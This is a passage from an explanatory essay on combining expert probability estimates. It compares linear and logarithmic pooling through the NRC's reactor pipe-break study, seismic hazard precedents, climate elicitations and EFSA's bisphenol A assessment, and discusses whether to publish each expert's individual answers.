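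A theorem by Philippe Mongin, cited by Elkin and Pettigrew, provides a more formal argument for the linear pool. When experts share the same values but not the same probabilities, only linear pooling guarantees that if every expert expects one option to be better than another, the pooled probabilities give the same ranking. The logarithmic pool can fail to do this for the earlier pair of experts, who agreed that the chance of a catastrophe was 10.1% but disagreed about its kind. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 and prevents both kinds, each of which would cost 100. Both experts expect to lose 10.1 without it, so both would buy it. The logarithmic pool over three outcomes gives a 2.2% chance of catastrophe, so the expected loss is only 2.2 and the safeguard isn't worth buying. This can't happen with a single yes-or-no event, because the logarithmic pool then lies between the experts' estimates.

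The guarantee disappears if the experts also value the outcomes differently. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two friends both want to see a film called *Ocean*. One thinks it is probably a nature documentary, the other thinks it is probably a heist film, and each would hate the kind of film the other expects. The linear pool gives each kind a 50% chance, and with those probabilities staying at home is the better choice by either friend's values.

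The linear pool's mean is also the wrong input when the loss isn't proportional to the probability. Ord considers an institution whose yearly chance of failing is 10% according to one expert and 0.1% according to another. Its expected life is 10 years under the first estimate and 1,000 years under the second, an average of 505 years. Treating the linear pool of 5.05% as a constant yearly rate would give 20 years, and the logarithmic pool would give about 96. If the value of a decision depends on how long the institution lasts, the analyst should average the lifetimes.

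### Where to put caution

Some decision-makers want to be more careful about a catastrophe than expected loss requires, perhaps because it would be irreversible. Choosing the linear pool for its higher figure is a poor way to do this, because the amount of extra caution then depends on how much the experts disagree.

| Two experts' estimates | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
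| 0.1% and 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1 |
| 1% and 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.51% | 5 |
| 10% and 0.001% | 0.11% | 5.0% | 47 |

If the experts agree, the linear pool adds no caution, although the catastrophe would be just as irreversible. It also raises the probability of unlikely benefits, as in Ord's gamble, so it can make a reckless option look better.

A regulator can express the same caution openly in the threshold for acting. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. A regulator who wants a tenfold margin can lower the threshold to 0.01%, where others can see the margin and dispute it. A regulator who also picks the linear pool for safety is counting the same caution twice.

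A regulator can also keep the experts' estimates separate and use a cautious decision rule. Elkin and Pettigrew describe one called Γ-Maximin, which judges each option by its worst expected result under any expert's probabilities. With estimates of 1% and 0.01%, a regulator following this rule would treat the risk of going without the safeguard as 1%. However, a single badly informed expert can determine the decision.

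### Can an analyst choose the rule for its answer?

Each side could accuse the other of picking a rule to get the answer it wants, and the charge is hard to dismiss because the direction of the difference is known in advance. If every estimate is below 50%, the linear pool is higher than the logarithmic pool whenever the experts disagree, and equal to it when they agree. Below 50%, each equal step up in log-odds adds more to the probability than the step before, so averaging the probabilities gives a higher result than averaging the log-odds and converting back. Before seeing any estimates, someone can therefore choose the linear pool to get a more alarming figure for a rare catastrophe, or the logarithmic pool to get a more reassuring one, so committing to a rule in advance, a common protection against this kind of bias, is not enough.

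Participants in the debate made concessions, which gives some reason to think they were not simply defending a conclusion. *Average probabilities, not log odds* called averaging log-odds "senseless", but its author later withdrew the word because of the method's good forecasting record. Sevilla conceded that neither theory nor that record established exactly when the logarithmic pool is better.

One way to test a choice of pooling rule is to apply the same rule to unlikely benefits. A campaigner who uses the linear pool for AI catastrophe should also accept it when a few optimists give a 10% chance that AI will end most diseases within a decade. A company that uses the logarithmic pool to report a low risk should also use it for the disease estimates, unless it can explain why the experts' disagreement there has a different cause.

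A better protection is to collect evidence that could favour either rule. Before pooling, the analyst can ask each expert how likely it is that the other camp's model is right, and whether the expert's figure already allows for that possibility. If an expert says 0.01% but gives a 5% chance to a model under which the risk is 10%, that model alone contributes 0.5% to the overall risk. The analyst should then ask for a revised estimate or treat the original as an estimate that assumes one model is right.

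## What happened when nuclear regulators had to choose?

The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used geometric means for the main estimates in their study of reactor pipe breaks. They also published the arithmetic-mean and mixture results, and did not recommend any one of the three for every purpose. For one size of break, the mean frequency from the mixture was 36 times the one from the geometric mean. The staff setting a design limit then chose a pipe size large enough to meet the Commission's guideline under either rule. Earlier NRC work had relied on the linear pool, and a dispute over earthquake risk had already shown how one expert can determine the pool's mean.

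### What each panelist supplied

Tregoning and colleagues, whose study the NRC published as NUREG-1829, sorted breaks into six categories by how fast the coolant escapes, from more than 100 gallons a minute to more than 500,000. They made separate estimates for boiling-water reactors, in which the cooling water turns to steam in the core, and pressurised-water reactors, in which high pressure keeps it liquid. The estimates cover pipes and vessels that fail as they age, but not stuck valves or strong earthquakes.

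US reactors had experienced a few small breaks but no large ones, and people are bad at judging tiny frequencies directly, so the staff asked for comparisons. Four of the 12 panelists first estimated how often breaks would occur in five closely defined sets of piping conditions, called base cases. Two of the four worked mainly from records of cracks and leaks, and two from computer models of how cracks grow. Their answers in one case differed by about ten orders of magnitude, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007), a transcript of a meeting between the staff and the agency's independent advisers. One model gave a frequency of around 1 in 100 quadrillion. Robert Tregoning told the advisers that this figure meant only that such a break was highly improbable under the model's assumptions.

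Each panelist then chose a base case as an anchor and judged how much more or less likely a break was elsewhere in the plant. For each comparison, the panelist gave a lower bound, a middle value and an upper bound. Panelists also had to explain their reasoning. Dennis Bley, one of the advisers, worried that anchors bias people's answers even when they know the anchor is artificial. Lee Abramson, the study's statistician, replied that the staff had no other way to get absolute numbers.

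The staff treated the three values as the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution whose spread could differ above and below the median. They multiplied each comparison by its anchor and added the results to get each panelist's total frequency for each size of break. Eight panelists supplied enough numbers for boiling-water reactors and nine for pressurised-water reactors.

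Before pooling the estimates, the staff made two adjustments that affected the results. They cut the distributions off at the 99.9th percentile when calculating means, because some upper bounds were 1,000 times the middle value. An untruncated lognormal with that spread has a mean 6,747 times its median, and that mean depends almost entirely on a part of the tail that no panelist had described. The staff also corrected for overconfidence, because the panelists' 90% ranges had contained the right answer only about half the time in a training exercise on health statistics. If a panelist's range was narrower than the panel's geometric mean range, the staff widened it to match.

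### Three sets of results

Besides the geometric means of the panelists' summary figures, the staff calculated arithmetic means of the same figures and a mixture of the panelists' whole distributions. The table shows all three for a break at least 7 inches wide in a boiling-water reactor.

| Breaks per million reactor-years | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
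| Geometric means | 0.09 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 29 |
| Arithmetic means | 1.6 | 52 | 260 | 1,000 |
| Mixture | 0.03 | 1.4 | 260 | 650 |

The last two rows necessarily have the same mean, but their medians differ by a factor of 37, and the mixture's median is even lower than the geometric one. A reader who saw only the medians would conclude that the mixture was the more reassuring result.

Most of the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means comes from one person, Panelist C. C expected a form of corrosion to cause 7-inch breaks in the main recirculation pipes almost as often as half-inch ones. Most of the others agreed that this corrosion mattered, but didn't think large breaks would be nearly as common as small ones. C's median for breaks of this size was more than 1,700 times the lowest panelist's. Eight means that average 260 add up to 2,080, and C's probably made up close to 2,000 of that,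 which is 2,000 breaks per million reactor-years, or 1 in 500 a year. Leaving C out would lower the geometric mean only from 7.3 to about 3.3.

The choice between geometric means and the mixture affected the results more than any other choice the staff made in the analysis. Without the overconfidence correction, switching from geometric means to the mixture raised the mean by a factor of 1.5 to 42, depending on the reactor type and the size of the break. The overconfidence correction the staff adopted at most doubled the group's mean frequencies. Pooling the estimates for pipes and for other components separately usually changed the results by less than a factor of two, and calculating the mean from the pooled percentiles changed it by less than 40%.

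The choice affected a decision about emergency cooling requirements. The existing rule required cooling that could cope with a complete break of a reactor's largest pipe, about 30 inches across. The NRC wanted to base the requirement on a smaller and more likely break. The Commission's guidance suggested a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, or 10 per million. For the 7-inch break, the geometric result is just below that figure, while the mixture's is 26 times as high as the figure.

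### The argument for the middle of the panel

Tregoning and colleagues wanted a group estimate near the centre of the panel's opinions. Their statistical model treats panelist $k$'s estimate $u_k$ as the true frequency $g$ multiplied by an error:

$$u_k = g\,e^{W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is normally distributed around zero, so a panelist's estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The natural estimate of $\ln g$ is the average of the $\ln u_k$, so the estimate of $g$ is the geometric mean of the $u_k$. The model also gives a confidence interval for $g$. For the mean frequency of a 7-inch break, the interval's upper limit is 60 per million, less than a quarter of the mixture's mean. A larger panel would narrow the interval, because the model assumes that panelists' errors cancel out.

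The staff's evidence that a group's centre is close to the truth came mainly from general-knowledge questions, including those in the training exercise. They argued that the comparison was fair because the panelists were experts on pipes, not on the frequency of events that had never happened. Abramson told the advisers that nobody was an expert on those numbers. His point seems to weaken the argument as much as support it, because if nobody is an expert, there is little reason to expect the errors to be centred on the truth, especially when the panelists have studied the same base cases and records. If they all overlooked a type of damage, all their estimates would be too low.

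The staff could check the results against experience only for the smallest breaks.

| Breaks of at least half an inch, per million reactor-years | Boiling-water | Pressurised-water |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 550 | 3,600 |
| Mean, geometric | 650 | 7,300 |
| Mean, mixture | 1,400 | 10,000 |

The geometric results are closer to the operating record for both types of reactor. This supports geometric pooling only modestly, because many panelists had based their estimates on the same records, and the two rules differ least where there are data. For pressurised-water reactors, the panel also had a reason to estimate above the record, since it expected a type of corrosion cracking to become more common.

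An outside reviewer, Brothers (2005), supported the staff in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, arguing that no rule suits every situation and that the geometric mean was a reasonable compromise. The usual case for a simple average assumes that the panelists' expertise is equally relevant to each question, which Brothers doubted here. Brothers also saw the geometric mean as a less drastic way to limit the influence of outliers than discarding them, as some analysts would. Brothers and the staff both cited a textbook by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, which recommends averaging probabilities in general but averaging log-odds when the probabilities are very low.

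Brothers illustrated the point with six experts. Five give frequencies close to 1 per million, averaging 1.05 per million, and the sixth disagrees.

| Sixth expert, per million | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 2.2 |

(The original table misprints the 0.90 as 8.5, without the factor of a millionth.) The geometric mean is closer to the majority when the outlier is high, but the arithmetic mean is closer when the outlier is low. Brothers favoured the geometric mean because most of the outliers in the pipe study were high. This defence depends on the panel's answers, so it could not have justified choosing the geometric mean before the staff saw them.

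It also doesn't hold for every size of break. For the largest breaks in boiling-water reactors, two panelists gave means about 100 times lower than the rest, and the median of the panelists' means was about five times the geometric mean. For the largest breaks in pressurised-water reactors, Panelist J's 95th percentile was below every other panelist's 5th. Even so, the geometric mean, the median and a geometric mean without the highest and lowest estimates agreed within about a factor of two, because the panel also had high outliers.

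### The objections

Tregoning said that the geometric mean met the study's objectives because it was close to the median of the group's opinions. George Apostolakis, who chaired the 2007 meeting, called this "really a tautology", since the staff had chosen the median as their objective. He described the preference for the middle as "a matter of aesthetics" and pointed out that it was inconsistent with the NRC's earlier practice.

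A stronger objection is that Panelist C had a physical argument, so the disagreement looks more like one between rival models than like random error. Someone who gives C's view a 1% chance of being right should add 20 per million to the frequency of a 7-inch break, and that addition alone is twice the guideline. Anyone who accepts 7.3 per million as the mean must be more than 99.6% sure that C is wrong. The staff never asked the other panelists whether they were that sure.

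The mixture, by contrast, gives C a weight of one in eight simply because there were eight panelists. The operating record suggests that this is too high. If C's mean were a fixed rate, 35 reactors running for 25 years would have had 1.75 such breaks on average, and the chance of having none would be 17%. Updating on a record with no breaks lowers C's weight from 12.5% to about 2.4%. This brings the mixture's mean down to roughly 50 per million, which is closer to the geometric result but still well above the guideline. This calculation is rough because C knew about the record and may already have allowed for it.

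Tregoning and colleagues rejected the mixture partly because it treats the panel as a random sample of all experts and estimates their average view. But a regulator who treats the panelists' views as rival models doesn't need to assume anything about how the NRC recruited the panelists.

Bley thought the panelists should question one another and perhaps move towards agreement, because their expertise was complementary. Tregoning replied that they had already questioned one another for at least two days, with all the estimates displayed anonymously. Everyone was free to revise their estimates, but few did. Abramson saw no point in seeking consensus on numbers that nobody was expert in, but Bley did not fully agree.

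The word "mean" in the Commission's guideline does not settle the matter either. If the panelists' views are rival models, the guideline should apply to the mixture's mean. The staff did not derive the geometric mean of the panelists' means from a group distribution, because they deliberately assumed no shape for one. The guideline also gave 1 in 100,000 only as an example, which Apostolakis found a little disturbing.

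### How the staff chose a break size

Greene (2005) reports in *Public Workshop on "Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process"*, a memo about a public meeting, that the pooling method drew more comments than any other part of the draft. The advisory committee had criticised the lack of firm recommendations. The staff answered that they couldn't recommend a set of frequencies without knowing exactly how someone would use it. The final version kept this position. Tregoning and colleagues admitted that it placed an extra burden on users, but thought users could best judge which results suited their purpose.

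The first users were other NRC staff, who had to choose the new design break. They considered all the sensitivity results, not only the main estimates. The table shows the approximate break size at which the frequency falls to 1 in 100,000 a year, interpolated between the published categories on log scales.

| Figure used as the frequency | Boiling-water | Pressurised-water |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, geometric | 6 inches | 4 inches |
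| Mean, mixture | 16 inches | 7 inches |
| 95th percentile, geometric | 13 inches | 6 inches |
| 95th percentile, mixture | 19 inches | 11 inches |
| Upper confidence limit of the geometric 95th percentile | 22 inches | 13 inches |
| Size the staff chose | about 20 inches | 10 to 12 inches |

If the staff had applied the guideline to the mean alone, the design break in boiling-water reactors would have been 6 or 16 inches, depending on the pooling rule. The staff chose sizes larger than either rule requires for the mean, and close to what the mixture's 95th percentile would require. Apostolakis joked that it was "a good thing you didn't show the 99th percentile" after noticing that the chosen sizes were near the top of the uncertainty bars on the staff's graph.

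This was a sensible way to avoid an argument that nobody could settle, but a larger design break gives plant owners less relief from the old requirement. The approach worked only because the acceptable sizes under the two rules were close enough. If the mixture had required a 30-inch break, the staff would have had to pick a rule or abandon the change.

Debate over the new requirement continued despite the margin. According to the NRC transcript, the advisory committee had already recommended against issuing the rule as drafted and asked for numerous changes. In August 2007 the Commission lowered the rule's priority and told the staff to add more defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection in case the main one fails.

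### The earlier precedents

The inconsistency Apostolakis mentioned was with NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five US plants. Its analysts combined experts' distributions with an equal-weight linear pool. Tregoning and colleagues explain that one of its principles was to preserve the uncertainty between alternative points of view when combining judgments. The pipe study's staff wanted a central group opinion instead. The two studies thus used different rules partly because their pooled figures served different purposes. But analysts feed pipe-break frequencies into the same kind of plant risk model that NUREG-1150 used, so a single risk calculation can include figures pooled under both rules.

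The NRC had also seen how much one outlier can affect a linear pool. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, each estimated how often strong earthquake shaking would reach nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their medians were similar at many sites, but Livermore's means were much higher.

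A longer upper tail alone can cause such a gap. Suppose two lognormal distributions have the same median, but the 95th percentile is 10 times the median in the first and 100 times in the second. The mean of the second is then about 19 times the mean of the first.

Much of Livermore's upper tail came from "Expert 5", one of its five ground-motion specialists, whose model predicted much stronger shaking from a given earthquake than the others' did. Livermore reported its results with and without Expert 5, which let readers see how much depended on one person. It did not tell them which version to use, so a plant owner and a safety campaigner could each quote the one they preferred. In the early 1990s Livermore questioned its experts again, and the revised means were closer to EPRI's.

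### From pooling formulas to procedures

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of specialists that included Apostolakis, to work out how such studies should be done. In its 1997 report, the committee concluded that the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical, and it focused more on how experts interact than on the formula that combines their answers.

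SSHAC separated two roles that earlier studies had often mixed. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator weighs all the credible models, including those of other experts. An integrator is responsible for the final distribution, which should represent the centre and range of what the informed technical community would believe. SSHAC set out four levels of study. At the lower levels, the integrator reviews the literature and consults experts. At the highest, a facilitator leads a panel through workshops in which the experts challenge one another's models before acting as evaluators. The integrator usually aims for equal weights and must justify any departure from them.

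Under this procedure, Panelist C would have argued the case for large corrosion breaks as a proponent. The others, as evaluators, would have had to estimate how likely C was to be right and include that possibility in their own distributions. An evaluator who gave C's model a 1% chance could no longer have reported a mean of 3 per million. The panelists' means would have moved closer together before pooling, so the choice between the two rules would have mattered less. The pipe study borrowed from SSHAC's methods, and its panelists discussed each other's reasoning, but the staff pooled each person's own estimates.

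The NRC's 1996 staff position on nuclear waste, NUREG-1563, also treats pooling as part of a longer procedure for expert elicitation, with nine steps from defining the objectives to documenting the results. The eighth step is combining the judgments, which includes deciding how to treat widely differing views. The agency's 2024 guidance, NUREG-2255, covers expert elicitation for risk-informed decisions more generally.

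The NRC's work on pipe breaks still uses the geometric mean. The agency was considering more highly enriched reactor fuel and needed to know whether the chosen break size still applied, so Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) updated the frequencies in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*. They reused the original panelists' results rather than convening a new panel. For each piping system, they divided the geometric mean of those results by the rate of cracks and leaks up to 2004, which gave the chance that such damage leads to a major break. They then multiplied that chance by a rate of damage that included experience up to 2024.

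For the three largest categories of break, the new frequencies are at least ten times lower than the original ones. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute this to better inspections, materials and water chemistry. The decrease is good news for pipe safety, but it provides little evidence about how to pool expert estimates, because the calculation still relies on the geometric mean of the 2004 panel's answers. Sallaberry and colleagues also ran a newer computer model of crack growth, and its results fell within or below the range of the original base cases. This is a weak test because the original estimates for a single case could differ by a factor of ten billion.

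## Why publish each expert's distribution beside the aggregate?

Some climate researchers who interview experts about uncertain quantities prefer to show every expert's distribution side by side rather than pool them, so that readers can see how far the experts disagree. Many models and decisions still need a single distribution, but an analyst can publish one together with the judgments behind it, so that readers can recompute the result and spot outliers or groups with opposing views. The main drawback is that experts may be less frank if others can identify them. Replacing names with codes reduces that risk and still allows most checks.

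### The case against combining

The climate and energy researcher David Keith argued against routine pooling in a 1996 essay, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, mainly because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. An equal-weight linear pool of rival models treats that share as the probability. Most geologists rejected continental drift in the 1920s, but a poll of them would not have measured the chance that continents move.

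The share also depends on whom the analyst invited. Granger Morgan explains in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that the aim is usually to learn the range of responsible opinion, so the panel should include every major school of thought rather than a representative sample. Suppose nine in ten specialists put a risk at 0.1% and the rest put it at 10%. If an analyst invites three people from each camp, the linear pool is 5.05%. A panel that matched the field would give 1.09%, but we can't tell from either figure which camp is right.

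Keith also argued that different audiences need different information. A modeller may need one curve, while a research funding agency needs to know what the experts disagree about.

Morgan generally prefers to show the range of judgments, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view if the experts use very different models of the science. Morgan's warning is strongest for judgments that feed into a non-linear model. Verbal summaries can also hide disagreement. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", their minimum probabilities spanned four orders of magnitude.

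### What the climate displays showed

In 1995 Morgan and Keith published interviews with 16 US climate scientists. One question was about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most of the experts' distributions overlapped widely, but one was narrow and centred well below 1°C.

If one of 16 experts were an outlier, that expert's estimate would appear in an equal-weight linear pool as a small separate bump with one-sixteenth of the probability. A logarithmic pool gives more weight to narrow distributions. If all the distributions were normal and the outlier's standard deviation were a fifth of everyone else's, the outlier would outweigh the other 15 experts combined.

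Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists for a 2007 study of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. All 12 expected it to weaken as greenhouse gases increased, but they disagreed much more about the chance that 4°C of warming by 2100 would trigger a collapse. Eight gave a probability clearly above zero, and three of those gave more than 40%. With equal weights, those three answers alone would put the linear pool above 10%. If even one of the other four experts said exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero. A reader given only the pooled figures could not tell that three experts put the chance above 40% while four saw little or no chance.

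Publishing each expert's distribution can show where experts agree as well as where they differ. In a 2010 study, Zickfeld and colleagues asked 14 scientists about warming under three paths of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. For a moderate increase in forcing, the experts' medians for warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8°C to 1.8°C, and the middle halves of some distributions did not overlap. But on the highest path, 13 of the 14 gave at least a 50% chance that the climate would undergo, or become committed to, a basic change of state. All 14 ranked clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures.

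### Why many users still want one distribution

Clemen and Winkler's 1999 review for risk analysts took the more practical view that a decision or risk model often needs a single distribution. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) share Keith's doubt about judging a view by how many experts hold it. They want analysts to report the diversity of opinion, but accept that some pooling may be necessary. In one of their examples, a Dutch study of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread during chicken processing, the model could not run on 12 experts' separate opinions about each parameter, so the team pooled them.

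If a report leaves out the aggregate, readers can also make their own. In the experiments in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022), people who saw two numerical forecasts tended to average them. An analyst who doesn't choose a pooling rule may still influence which one readers use through the choice of a chart's axis. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the point halfway between them is about 0.5% on a linear axis and 0.1% on a logarithmic one. A reader who judges the middle by eye is therefore using something close to a linear pool on the first chart and a logarithmic pool on the second.

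Readers may also respond to the disagreement itself. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked US insurers to price several hazards. The insurers charged more when the probability was uncertain than when it was well specified. They tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes when experts contradicted one another than when experts agreed on a vague range, but less for fire. So showing disagreement doesn't necessarily make people more cautious.

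Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, look for a way to combine experts' judgments while keeping their disagreements visible. Both helped write a major 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity, which they say, like almost all earlier ones, did not necessarily make clear how its authors handled disagreements.

Marvel and Webb separate three things that experts can disagree about: the evidence, the model used to interpret it, and the prior probabilities for the model's parameters. To show the effect of the evidence, they compare two estimates of conditions in the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. With the same simple model and the same prior, the 2020 assessment's estimates of cooling and forcing give a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 1.2°C to 3.7°C, while those from a separate 2020 study give 2.6°C to 4.7°C. Marvel and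 Webb caution that the second study may be overconfident and biased towards a colder ice age. If two experts reported only these final ranges, a reader couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the ice age or about how the climate works.

Marvel and Webb therefore propose that future assessments estimate the evidence from the published literature, specify the candidate models, and ask experts for their priors. The assessment would then give more weight to models that fit the evidence better. This partly answers Keith's objection, because a model's weight would no longer depend only on how many panel members favour it. Someone must still decide how much each expert's prior counts, so the assessment needs to publish the priors too.

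### An assessment that published both

The European Food Safety Authority took a middle course in its assessment of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings. In *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023) had to set a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm. They started from a dose of 8.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight, derived from an increase in certain immune cells in mice. They then had to judge whether the lowest harmful dose might be below this, which would call for a stricter limit.

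The analysis covered 21 groups of health effects. Sixteen experts judged the two that mattered most, allergic lung inflammation and cellular immunity, and two or three specialists judged each of the others. Lambré and colleagues reported an equal-weight average of the experts' judgments and an envelope running from the lowest judgment to the highest. The averages are ranges because experts could give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

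| Probability that the lowest harmful dose is below 8.2 nanograms | Average | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the 21 groups of effects | 56–72% | 5–100% |
| Experts' final overall judgments | 57–73% | 44–98% |

The envelope is much narrower in the second row, although the experts made little or no adjustment to the figures calculated from their own answers, because the analysts built the two envelopes differently. For the first row, they took the extreme judgments within each group of effects and combined them, even if the judgments came from different people. For the second, they took the lowest and highest of the 16 experts' overall judgments. These overall judgments also varied less because each expert started from a calculation that used averaged judgments for the other 19 groups.

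An envelope can exaggerate disagreement. In an invented example, two experts estimate the chances of two independent kinds of harm. One says 10% and 60%, and the other says 60% and 10%, so both think there is a 64% chance of at least one kind of harm. Combining the lowest answers for each kind gives 19%, and combining the highest gives 84%, so the envelope for the total is wide even though the experts agree on it exactly.

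The panel that set the limit saw both the average and the envelope and based its decision on the average. It wanted a starting dose with an even chance of being above or below the lowest harmful dose. Halving the dose brought the averaged probability to 43–57%, so the panel applied an extra safety factor of 2 on top of the standard factor of 25, which produced a limit of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram a day. By the same test, an expert who put the probability at the original dose at 44% would have needed no extra factor, while one who put it at 98% would probably have needed a factor well above 2.

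The extra factor did not affect the main conclusion. Without it, the limit would have been about 0.3 nanograms, and the lowest average exposure for any age group was 30 nanograms, about 90 times as much. Working out the decision separately for each expert, or at least for those with the most extreme estimates, is a good way to find out whether a disagreement matters before arguing over how to pool the estimates.

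Lambré and colleagues also traced the disagreement to the experts' estimates of the lowest harmful dose, which differed by several orders of magnitude for both allergic lung inflammation and cellular immunity. For lung inflammation, the estimates depended heavily on one mouse study, which had found an effect at the lowest dose it tested, equivalent to about 0.1 nanograms in humans. The data did not allow the usual dose analysis, so each expert had to judge what a better study would have found. A reader who saw only the average of 57–73% would not learn that a new study of this one effect could settle much of the dispute.

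### What readers can do with the individual answers

Two very different panels can have the same linear pool and the same logarithmic pool, so reporting both pools is not a substitute for publishing the individual answers. This invented example shows two such panels of six experts each.

| | Divided panel | Panel with one outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | three at 2%, three at 0.02% | one at 5.5%, five at 0.1% |
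| Linear pool | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Linear pool without one of the highest estimates | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The individual estimates show that one panel has two camps and the other has a near-consensus with one dissenter. They also let a reader recalculate the aggregate without a particular expert or with another pooling rule. Removing one expert from the divided panel makes little difference, and the important question there is which camp is right. In the other panel, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the dissenter knows something that the others don't, much as the nuclear regulators' results depended on Panelist C.

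Reporting the lowest and highest answers alongside the average helps, but the gap between them tends to grow with the size of the panel. Suppose experts' estimates of a small risk follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest of five estimates will typically be about 200 times the lowest. With 20 experts, the ratio is about 5,000, even though disagreement in the field is the same. A reader who saw only the extremes could easily conclude that the larger panel was more divided.

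Knol and colleagues describe a team that interviewed experts about the risks of genetically modified crops and at first reported mostly the mean, minimum and maximum of their answers. In later papers the team published the experts' answers separately, because it considered their disagreement one of its most important findings.

For a yes-or-no event, readers need only the list of probabilities to recompute a pool. For a quantity, they need each expert's full distribution, or the percentiles and the curve the analyst fitted to them. Lambré and colleagues found that replacing their fitted curves with the experts' original histograms made very little difference. That is reassuring for a decision that depended on the middle of the distribution, but it doesn't show that the choice of curve matters little in an extreme tail.

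Readers also need the experts' reasons. Morgan describes interviews in which a colleague points out that an expert's answer conflicts with another group's results. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often, the expert knows the work but distrusts it, perhaps because of how the group calibrated its instrument. Readers who are told this reason can check the calibration, but they can't learn the reason from the distribution alone. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a review of elicitation in medicine, recommends that studies report both the experts' rationale and the method of pooling.

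### What publication can cost

Experts may give different answers if they expect readers to know who said what. Knol and colleagues call this motivational bias and list legal liability, professional responsibility and standing among peers as possible causes. An employee of the product's manufacturer may hesitate to give a high risk estimate, and a campaigner may hesitate to give a low one. The bias could therefore push a pooled estimate up or down, and there is little evidence about its size.

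Some experts may not take part. The team studying modified crops struggled to recruit people from regulatory agencies because some were too busy and others were uncomfortable criticising another regulator's risk assessment. If the people under most pressure stay away, the panel loses their knowledge, and readers won't be able to tell from the published distributions that it is missing.

Withholding names may not conceal who the experts are. Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, interviewed six experts about restoring Swiss rivers. They withheld names and affiliations but listed each expert's research fields and approximate years of experience. One entry describes a fish ecologist with 35 years of experience, including work with radio telemetry, whom others in the field could probably identify. An unusual answer can also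 reveal who an expert is. Few climate scientists had publicly argued for a sensitivity well below 1°C, so specialists reading the 1995 display could probably have guessed who gave that estimate.

Selective quotation is another risk. If five experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, a campaigner can cite the highest and a company the lowest, and both can truthfully attribute their figure to an expert on the panel. Withholding the estimates doesn't prevent this, because advocates can still choose between the linear and logarithmic pools if the report gives both. When the full list is public, a critic can at least show that a quoted figure is one of the extremes. An analyst can make selective quotation harder by printing the aggregate and the range in the same sentence.

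Anonymity lets people speak more freely but means that nobody has to answer for an individual judgment, according to *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies. The guide recommends that researchers report whether, when and how they used anonymity. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a review of ways to trace foodborne disease, notes that when experts are kept apart as well as anonymous, their answers are more independent, but the analyst can't check whether they understood the questions.

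### Names, codes and unlinked answers

An analyst can publish individual answers in three ways. Named publication puts each expert's name beside their answers. Coded publication replaces the name with an arbitrary number or letter that stays the same for every question. Unlinked publication lists the answers to each question separately, without showing which answers came from the same person.

| What a reader can check | Named | Coded | Unlinked |
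|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight pools for one question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of dropping an extreme answer to one question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of dropping one expert from the whole study | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether an expert's answers to different questions fit together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of weighting experts by past accuracy | Yes, if scores are available | Only if the report gives scores by code | No |
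| Whether an expert has a conflict of interest | Yes, from public records | Only if the report gives interests by code | No |
| Whether an answer matches the expert's public statements | Yes | No | No |

Unlinked answers are enough for a single question but can mislead if a risk depends on several. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a system fails and the chance that a failure becomes a disaster. The published answers are 10% and 1% for the first question, and 50% and 5% for the second. If the expert who said 10% also said 50%, the two experts' overall risks are 5% and 0.05%, which average about 2.5%. If the expert who said 10% also said 5%, both overall risks are 0.5%. A reader with unlinked answers can't tell whether the average is 2.5% or 0.5%.

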